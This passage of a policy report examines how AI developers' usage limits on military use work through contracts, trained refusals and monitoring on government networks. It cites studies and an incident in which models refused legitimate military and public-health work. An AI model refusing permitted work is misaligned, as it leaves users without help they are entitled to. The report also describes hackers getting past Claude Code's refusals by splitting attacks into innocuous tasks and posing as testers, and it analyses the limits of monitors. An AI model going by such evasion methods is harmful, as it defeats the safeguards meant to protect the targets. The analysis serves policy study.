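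Hegseth argued for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. His argument supports accepting some errors from the models, but it is much less persuasive about surveillance, where the worry is that the model will work as intended.

Developers can argue that other suppliers also limit what they sell. A company that believes its product will fail at a task has an ordinary commercial reason to rule out that use. Its limit applies only to its own product, so the Pentagon can still buy from a competitor. This argument gets weaker if every developer adopts the same limit, because the companies would then in effect be making military policy. If the Pentagon requires every contract to permit any lawful use, no developer can sell to it and keep a limit stricter than the law.

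GSA proposed similar terms for purchases across the government. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a contractor to grant an irrevocable licence to use its AI for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The draft would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms and made an integrator responsible for the developer's compliance.

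Two less prominent provisions softened it. An agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a willing agency could have restored a usage limit. The ban on refusals also did not require anyone to retrain a model, so a developer whose model had learned to refuse a request might have been in breach with no duty to fix the cause.

Industry objected, and in June GSA published a much narrower draft. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and to features that the developer sold commercially. GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) lists many further changes but no return of the broad licence. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class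 deviation", which GSA can apply before going through formal rulemaking.

The final clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains. Its effect on a usage policy probably depends on what the agency has ordered. The clause would likely override a ban on surveillance if the order calls for tracking people, but the ban wouldn't conflict with an order for a model to answer letters from taxpayers.

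The clause also gives agencies a less direct kind of leverage by letting them suspend use of a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says this phrase could mean very different things to different people. An official could conceivably apply it to a model that objects to a surveillance request.

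### The terms reported for Google, xAI and others

The Pentagon's agreements with developers are mostly secret, so outsiders learn about them largely from the press. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. OpenAI accepted similar language but added its own limits and safeguards.

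In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported terms state that the system is not intended for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But they give Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

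If Google complained of a breach under this wording, a Pentagon lawyer would have several answers. "Should not" is weaker than "must not" and reads more like advice than a promise. The phrase about human oversight permits autonomous weapons if the oversight is appropriate, without specifying who decides whether it is. The veto sentence makes it hard for Google to argue that it may withhold service over a lawful operation it dislikes.

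The sentence denying Google a veto covers only *lawful* decisions, so Google could still object to an illegal one. To do so, it would have to know about the operation and persuade someone that the Pentagon's lawyers had misread the law. The reported terms nearly match Hegseth's position that no vendor should have a veto.

### What "lawful" permits

The law is a demanding standard for many military uses. Deliberately killing civilians, for example, is a war crime whatever software is used to choose the target. But the law is much more permissive about autonomous weapons and surveillance, the subjects of Anthropic's two limits.

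The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and a legal review. In most cases, senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

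The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets with no further human decision, and sets out how to get them approved. Some weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for others when there is an urgent military need. The directive covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. It largely doesn't cover software that recommends targets to an officer, as Maven does.

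It is debatable whether breaching the directive would be unlawful, because it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can amend without asking Congress. A unit that fielded a weapon without the required approval would be disobeying the Pentagon's leadership, but it might still be within an "any lawful use" clause unless the contract also required compliance with policy.

Legal limits on surveillance are stronger. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of Americans, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. An executive order and rules approved by the attorney general govern what the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may collect, keep and search about Americans. A "lawful use" clause would not permit an agency to feed a model communications it had wiretapped illegally.

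These protections are much weaker when the government buys its data. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations, and brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which was buying location data that included Americans' phones, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read this decision as requiring a warrant for data sold on the open market. The Pentagon's intelligence rules likewise treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

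The agency also told Wyden that it kept the American records separate, and that staff had received permission to search them five times in two and a half years. Those restraints are real, but they come from the agency's own rules. With a capable model, an agency could combine every location record with property registers and social media posts to profile each person in a city. The law mostly regulates how the government obtains each piece of information, and places far fewer limits on what it can infer from the combination.

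This is the best argument for a surveillance limit that goes beyond the law. The government can respond that Congress knows about data brokers and could restrict purchases from them, and that a company should not impose a prohibition that legislators have declined to enact. Congress may be the proper body to decide, but a developer may still reasonably refuse to build the tool before it does.

### When the law changes

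Contract wording determines whether a later change in law or policy weakens a limit. The table compares four possible clauses for an armed drone that chooses its own targets.

| Contract wording | Under the 2023 directive | If the Pentagon drops the required reviews | If Congress bans the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed; unclear whether skipping the reviews breaks the contract | Allowed without reviews | Forbidden |
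| "In line with Directive 3000.09" | Allowed after the required reviews | Allowed without reviews | Forbidden |
| "In line with Directive 3000.09 as of January 2023" | Allowed after the required reviews | Contract still requires the reviews | Forbidden |
| "No attack without a human decision on the target" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the last clause adds a limit from the start. The dated reference adds none when the parties sign the contract, but it will add one if the Pentagon later relaxes its policy. That is quite possible, because Hegseth's January memorandum ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

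A surveillance clause that only requires lawful use would likewise become stricter if Congress banned the purchase of location data, and looser if the president loosened the executive order on intelligence collection, in both cases without the developer's consent. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans written into the contract itself would survive the president's change, although the parties could still argue about what "mass" means.

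A clause that restates the law is still useful to a developer because it makes illegal use of the model a breach of contract, which gives the developer a claim and possibly grounds to withdraw. Without the clause, a developer usually has no standing to complain that an agency has used its model illegally against somebody else. But even with the clause, the developer has to show that the use was illegal, and until it does, it will probably have to keep supplying the model on the basis of the government's own legal opinion that the use is lawful.

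Even a limit that is independent of the law lasts only as long as the contract. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two years. When such an agreement ends, the government can make the "any lawful use" clause a condition of the next one.

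## Limits trained into the model

Developers already train models to refuse certain requests from ordinary customers, which lets them enforce limits without a lawsuit. They could try to hold an army to a ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in the same way, but it is hard to train refusals that match such a ban.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it has little tendency to refuse requests. The developer later trains it to refuse some of them. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically use carefully chosen safety examples for this training. Some examples pair a request with the answer the developer wants, so a request for a nerve agent recipe might be paired with a polite refusal. In another method, the model produces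 several answers, a person or a second model picks the best, and training makes similar answers more likely. The finished model then tends to refuse requests that resemble those it refused in training, including ones the developer never thought of.

Anthropic also trains Claude on general principles, which it calls a constitution. These include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting "individual privacy and political freedom", according to the company's chief science officer, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in a second lawsuit over the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Claude might therefore object to a surveillance request unlike anything in its training examples, but it is also harder to predict when it will object.

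Refusals are part of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so they remain in place on a classified network, where they are unusually important. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, safeguards that watch for harmful activity, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards cannot intervene and the usage policy is only a promise, so only training can stop a use by itself.

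A mistaken refusal travels with the model too, and may persist until Anthropic delivers the next one.

### Requests without their context

Usage policies mostly regulate what a customer is trying to do, but the model has only the request and any documents that come with it. Not knowing the customer's purpose matters less when the answer is dangerous whoever asks for it, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

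Mass surveillance is different because a single request may not reveal it. Suppose an agency has the location records of a million phones, and its software sends them to a model one phone at a time, asking for a summary of the owner's week. A detective with a warrant might send the same prompt about one suspect. The model handles each request separately, so its input doesn't show the other 999,999. Someone with access to the logs could count the requests, but the model has to refuse or comply without that count. The records also may not show whether the phone's owner is American.

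Trained limits look more promising for autonomous weapons, because the model itself might give the order to fire. The D.C. Circuit described a possible system in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are satisfied, and launches the strike. A developer could train the model never to launch a strike without human approval. But the approval would reach the model through the surrounding software, and if that software reported every strike as approved, the model would have no independent way to check. The limit also wouldn't apply if an engineer left the firing to ordinary software and used the model only to identify whether a picture shows a truck.

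The same lack of context makes models refuse legitimate work. An officer planning a convoy may ask how insurgents hide roadside bombs, and an insurgent may ask the same question. Training the model to refuse keeps the answer from the insurgent but also from the officer. The model could consider a user's claim to be a soldier, but anyone can make that claim on a public website. On a military network the claim is usually true, which is a good reason to train a separate version for military customers.

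Separate training for the uses the contract permits tends to weaken the refusals that might have stopped forbidden ones. The Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and a model that refused to help with hacking would be useless for them. But a model trained to help break into a foreign network would probably help break into an American one too, because the code may be identical.

Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its two limits when Claude runs on Pentagon systems. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless stressed that the company admits to building restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Training does make Claude refuse some requests, but not necessarily the ones the contract forbids, so it could refuse to help a commander with permitted work and still assist a forbidden operation.

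### The CDC incident

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The refusals probably occurred because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons, though the court's account of the incident does not describe the prompts.

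Anthropic said that when it learned of the problem, it worked promptly with partner companies and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. During its negotiations with the Pentagon that winter, it called the problem "now almost resolved". The court didn't explain what Anthropic and its partners changed.

Government lawyers raised the incident repeatedly in the lawsuit, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit gave refusals more weight. It noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the court also found it reasonable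 for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block national-security work.

The incident is good evidence that a refusal can obstruct a customer by accident, but weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct one on purpose. It may also have been easier to fix than a similar problem in classified work, because a health agency can usually show its supplier the prompt that failed, while an intelligence unit may have to describe the problem without revealing what it asked.

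### How often models refuse military questions

Two 2026 studies measured refusals on military questions and got very different results. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models. Their main test consists of 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans wrote realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask, but they also looked for ones that a model was likely to refuse. The results therefore don't show how often soldiers would encounter refusals in ordinary use.

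The company tested 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model classified the reply as a refusal on grounds of safety or policy, an evasive answer, or an admission of ignorance. The table gives results for some of the public models.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evasive | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
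| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

The blank replies probably came from filters outside the model, which a military deployment could remove more easily than trained refusals. Refusal rates also depended on settings. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised Grok 4.1 Fast's refusal rate from 42% of the questions to 83%.

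EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are unsuitable for soldiers. It also keeps the veterans' questions private, so outsiders can't check how many a usage policy would forbid, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit the questions. The public models were not special government versions, so the figures don't measure how often Claude Gov refuses.

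*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks what limits a commander's right to carry out an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, and most refused none. GPT-5 Mini answered all of them, although it refused about 95% of the veterans' questions.

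The difference between the tests explains much of the gap. The multiple-choice questions cover rules that restrain violence, and the researchers screened them to avoid violent content. The veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Even so, Johns and colleagues found refusals that seemed to be triggered by terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" in questions about when soldiers may lawfully use force. The models appear to have reacted to words associated with violence rather than to a forbidden purpose.

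Neither study measured the opposite error, in which a model helps with work that the usage policy forbids. The tests therefore can't distinguish a model that is excellent at recognising legitimate requests from one that answers everything.

The researchers also disagree about whether a military model should refuse requests. FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to have no refusals, because soldiers need accurate information quickly and their work is inherently violent. Johns and colleagues agree that a wrongful refusal can leave an officer without help at a critical moment, but they want models to distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones. They also suggest a separate program to check answers against military rules and refer doubtful cases to a person. Their approach is better if the model can make the distinction, but for many uses the prompt doesn't contain the information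 needed to make it. Removing refusals would make a model more useful to soldiers, but it would also remove the only limit that can stop a use without anyone's cooperation.

### Versions for governments

With Claude Gov, announced in June 2025, Anthropic tried to reduce refusals without eliminating them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models could work in top-secret environments. Anthropic said it built them using feedback from government customers.

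Making the models refuse less often with classified documents is a sensible change. A secret document pasted into a public chatbot may well have been stolen or leaked, so a cautious answer is reasonable. On a classified network, secret documents are routine, and refusing to summarise them would protect nobody.

Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. But its statement that the Claude Gov models "refuse less" covers only classified information and doesn't include a refusal rate. It doesn't show whether Claude Gov would rank protesters by how dangerous they seem, or propose a building to bomb. The customer can test the model to find out, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description.

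Less is known about the versions that other developers supply. Built In reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift "all guardrails" for government users in unclassified settings. "Guardrails" could mean trained refusals, or it could mean filters or usage-policy clauses, which a company can remove without retraining the model. In a 2026 report on the prototype agreements, Biddle wrote that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no", so the Pentagon evidently cared about the model's behaviour as well as the contract.

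### Open-weight models

Llama was open-weight, so Meta could not control who ran it. Its licence banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other purposes, so the ban clearly covered an army that wanted a military chatbot.

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had adapted from an early version of Llama to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

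ChatBIT may not have been very useful. Its makers added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta research executive called "a drop in the ocean", and they didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. But the licence didn't stop them from building it.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It could do little else. It could not switch off copies that it did not host. It could have sued for breach of the licence, but a suit against Chinese military institutes would probably have failed, and even winning would not have erased the copies. Meta could have kept its next model private, but this would have denied the model to every other user and left the Chinese researchers with the version they already had. It also had no technical way to discover the project, which became known because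 the researchers wrote about it.

Meta made its exception for US defence agencies and their contractors in the same month that Pomfret and Pang's report appeared. The exception allowed American forces to use Llama but did not stop Chinese forces from using it without permission. In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge, because people can modify a model once it is public. Since Pomfret and Pang's report, Chinese developers have also published capable models of their own. DeepSeek R1, for example, answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model that EdgeRunner tested. Chinese military laboratories now need Llama much less, so even a perfectly enforced ban would achieve less than it would have in 2024.

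Refusals can survive when another company adapts an open-weight model. After EdgeRunner trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military tasks, the model still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% before. But anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing. Closed models such as Claude are protected from this only while their developers control who can retrain them. A developer that gave a government the parameters and permission to alter them would again depend on the contract to keep the refusals in place.

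## What a developer can see of government use

Misuse that a model can't recognise from a single request may be obvious to someone who sees all the requests together. Developers look at requests this way on their commercial services, which helps them find misuse the model fails to refuse. They lose most of that ability when the model runs on a government's network.

### How monitoring works on a commercial service

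A commercial customer's prompt goes to computers that the developer controls, which log the prompt, the answer, the account and the time. Developers generally keep these logs for a limited period, and some business customers negotiate almost immediate deletion, so even commercial monitoring has gaps.

Classifiers then score the exchange for signs of particular forbidden uses, such as weapons development. The developer decides what happens at each score. At a very high score, software may block the answer before the customer sees it. At a moderately high one, the customer may get the answer while the conversation is queued for human review. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also affects more innocent customers.

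The reviewers read flagged conversations, often aided by another model's summary, and look at the account's other activity. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask the same question, but their other questions will probably differ. If the reviewers decide that a customer has broken the usage policy, the developer can close the account and any linked accounts.

Developers also publish threat reports about some of the misuse they find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations. The hackers got Claude to do most of the work by splitting their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and claiming to be testing a client's defences. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not prevent this, but Anthropic's monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and the company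 spent ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts as it found them. The hackers broke into a few of their targets before they were stopped.

### How accurate a weapons classifier is

In August 2025, Anthropic published test results for a classifier designed to detect work on nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, kept it at a classification level that allowed sharing, and gave it to Anthropic.

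To protect the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's customers, the two organizations tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

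The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless prompts, because the test seems to have included few of them. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts but made errors on only 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have concerned weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, and a 3% rate would be far too high for a large commercial service.

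The true detection rate may also be lower than reported. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. The test therefore mainly measured how well the classifier recognises the signs on the NNSA's list, and a weapons designer who avoided those signs might be harder to catch.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic, but did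 not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for that traffic.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported a newer figure from real traffic, for a different system. Its updated classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) blocked about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

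A classifier for Anthropic's two limits would be much harder to build than one for nuclear weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to shape a plutonium core, and the NNSA knows the warning signs. A classifier for mass surveillance would need a list of the ways intelligence agencies carry it out, but the people best placed to write that list work for the agencies the classifier would monitor.

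### What remains on a government network

Claude Gov kept only this system's risk monitor, which could not block an answer and whose scores Anthropic could not read, according to the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear who, if anyone, read the scores. Anthropic could not see the prompts either, so it had nothing to review and no account it could close. Even if it learned of a breach, it could not publish a threat report that quoted classified prompts.

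The court took these facts from Anthropic's evidence, chiefly a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could see and do, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage military operations. But the evidence is still fairly strong, because the government controls the networks, would have benefited from proving Ramasamy wrong, and did not rebut his declaration.

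Any other developer whose model runs entirely on a customer's closed network will have the same difficulty unless the customer agrees to share information.

A government customer has good reasons to refuse to share its logs with the developer. If a unit planning a raid asked a model hundreds of questions about one city's power grid and one politician's bodyguards, anyone reading the logs could guess the plan. If the developer kept copies, foreign spies would have another place to look for them, and the government would have to trust the developer's security as well as its own.

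A developer may still hear about a use indirectly. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance with its policies, and a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied. Neither statement explains how Anthropic would have learned of a breach that its partners missed or chose not to mention.

The customer could also tell the developer how it uses the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders discussed exceptions to the two limits. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic would then have learned of a forbidden use before it happened, but only if the Pentagon chose to call. If the customer doesn't disclose its use, a developer may have to rely on journalists,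 as Microsoft did in 2025 when it reviewed an Israeli military customer's use of its services.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban personnel, according to the two countries' governments. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the raid, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did.

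Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. He argued that it played no meaningful role, partly because language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of one of Palantir's custom applications. That percentage is weak evidence, since a small component can still be important. Anthropic refused to comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

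There are several conflicting accounts of what Anthropic asked afterwards:

- A senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*).
- Albergotti placed the conversation at a regular check-in between the two companies. The Palantir executive inferred that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the exchange to the Pentagon.
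- The Wall Street Journal's sources described an Anthropic employee asking a Palantir counterpart *how* the military had deployed Claude, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.
- Another administration official told reporters that Anthropic had "expressed concern over the Maduro raid" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).
- Anthropic called Albergotti's account false. It denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, and said that it had not discussed the matter with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

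These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical conversation in which somebody asked about the raid. The claim that Anthropic disapproved seems to be based largely on one Palantir executive's inference.

The lawsuit produced some better evidence. Michael told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court did not name the operation, but the description fits the raid. The court found no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and the government did not dispute that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. So someone at Anthropic quite likely asked about the use, but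 there is little evidence that the company objected.

The question still alarmed the Pentagon. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael recalled worrying that the software might go down or refuse a request in "the next fight like this one" and leave American forces at risk. He told Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how heavily they depended on one supplier.

Anthropic had no way to alter the copy of Claude already on the Pentagon's network, so its disapproval of a raid could not have caused Claude to refuse partway through. Michael was right that such a refusal could be dangerous.

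The episode is discouraging for any developer that wants to check how a government uses its model. Asking Palantir, the integrator, was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out, and the question alone damaged its relationship with the Pentagon. Palantir had little reason to keep the conversation private, because the Pentagon is one of its most important customers and, Albergotti writes, Palantir declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology.

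### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

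President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude the day before, but the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Claude was still part of Maven, which US forces used to generate and rank targets and match weapons to them. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Press investigations suggest the school became a target because of an old record. Bloomberg's sources said military files still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. An intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the strike planners missed the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working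 from outdated information.

These reports largely agree about the bad record, but they don't establish what Claude did with it. The Decoder refers to earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, which makes its involvement more plausible. But Maven contains several kinds of AI, and ordinary database software could have added a site marked as a military facility to the list.

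Amodei, too, said of the strike in a Bloomberg interview in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still thought the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the military had followed this principle if he did not know how it had used Claude.

That objection is partly right. Amodei could reasonably infer from Maven's design that an officer had approved the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, later said he believed a person had made the decision. But neither cited a record of it. Amodei's statement is best understood to mean only that if Claude helped select the school and a person then approved the attack, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons did not forbid it.

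Seeing the prompts would therefore probably not have given Anthropic a breach to act on. But Anthropic's limit relies on a human decision to catch the model's mistakes, and Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. If so, the human decision satisfied Anthropic's rule but did not provide the protection the rule depends on. Anthropic therefore needed to know whether Claude repeated the bad record, missed evidence against it, or had no part in selecting the school, and it could have checked this with the prompts and answers.

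The Pentagon has the records but has been slow to release its findings. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress pressed for the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published them or announced a release date.

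### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the government did let somebody monitor a military system for forbidden uses. If the system had 100,000 users, roughly the number Harper reported for Maven, and each sent 100 prompts a day, it would handle ten million prompts daily. Suppose 1,000 of those are forbidden, and a classifier detects 95% of forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones. These numbers are invented, but the detection rate is close to that of the nuclear classifier, and the false-alarm rate is only twice the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's updated classifiers blocked.

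The classifier would catch 950 of the 1,000 forbidden prompts. It would also flag 0.1% of the 9,999,000 permitted prompts, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in twelve alarms would be real. False alarms would outnumber real ones because permitted prompts are so much more common than forbidden ones.

The proportion depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how often users break the rules:

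| Forbidden prompts per day | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The last row describes a customer that nearly always follows the rules, as most government users probably do. Its reviewers would read about a thousand false alarms for every real one and might well stop paying attention.

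The false-alarm rate may also be above 0.1% in a military system. On a public service, the nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and soldiers routinely discuss weapons and attacks. A classifier for surveillance would have to distinguish forbidden monitoring of Americans from permitted monitoring of foreigners, often in prompts that don't mention nationality.

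If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 10,950 alarms, they would need about 910 hours a day, or more than 110 people working eight-hour shifts. They could save a lot of time by grouping the alarms. In the example, every ten users produce an average of one false alarm a day, so a ten-person office that produced 300 would stand out. But false alarms would probably cluster too. A unit that chooses targets would trigger a weapons classifier far more often than a payroll office, even if it followed every rule. Grouping also wouldn't help reviewers much in finding a single forbidden request.

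### Who could review the alarms

On a classified network, a reviewer needs a security clearance, the customer's permission to see the material, and a place to read it. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects did not give its staff access to the prompts. A developer could negotiate for access, and OpenAI has arranged for some of its cleared staff to be involved in its Pentagon work. A developer's own reviewers would know its usage policy and model better than anyone else. But they could not freely tell uncleared colleagues what they had read, so the company's executives might have to decide whether to confront the Pentagon over a warning that the reviewers could not fully explain.

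The integrator's cleared staff may already work with the system, so they would be easier to use. But they would be reporting their own customer for breaking another company's rules, and Palantir's response to a mere question about the Maduro raid suggests how reluctant an integrator might be to do that.

The government's own lawyers and compliance officers have the best access. They can look up whether an operation had approval and whether the people under surveillance were American, which an outside reviewer often couldn't tell from a prompt. But their job is to enforce the law and the agency's rules. If the usage policy forbids something that the law allows, they may have no reason to report it unless the contract requires them to.

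The parties could combine these approaches by having government staff review the alarms while a few developer employees with security clearances check a random sample. The sample would have to be large, or weighted towards the most suspicious users. In the example, only one prompt in 10,000 is forbidden, so 1,000 random prompts would probably contain none. A random 1,000 alarms would include about 87 forbidden prompts, but none that the classifier had missed.

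A more modest arrangement would give the developer only the number of alarms in each category, without the prompts. Even these counts could be sensitive, because a sudden rise in alarms about targeting might reveal a coming attack. Delaying the figures by a few months would reduce that risk, but the developer would learn very little from them. In the example, it would see about 10,950 alarms a day, compared with 10,000 if nobody had broken the rules.

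## Who hosts the model and runs its safeguards

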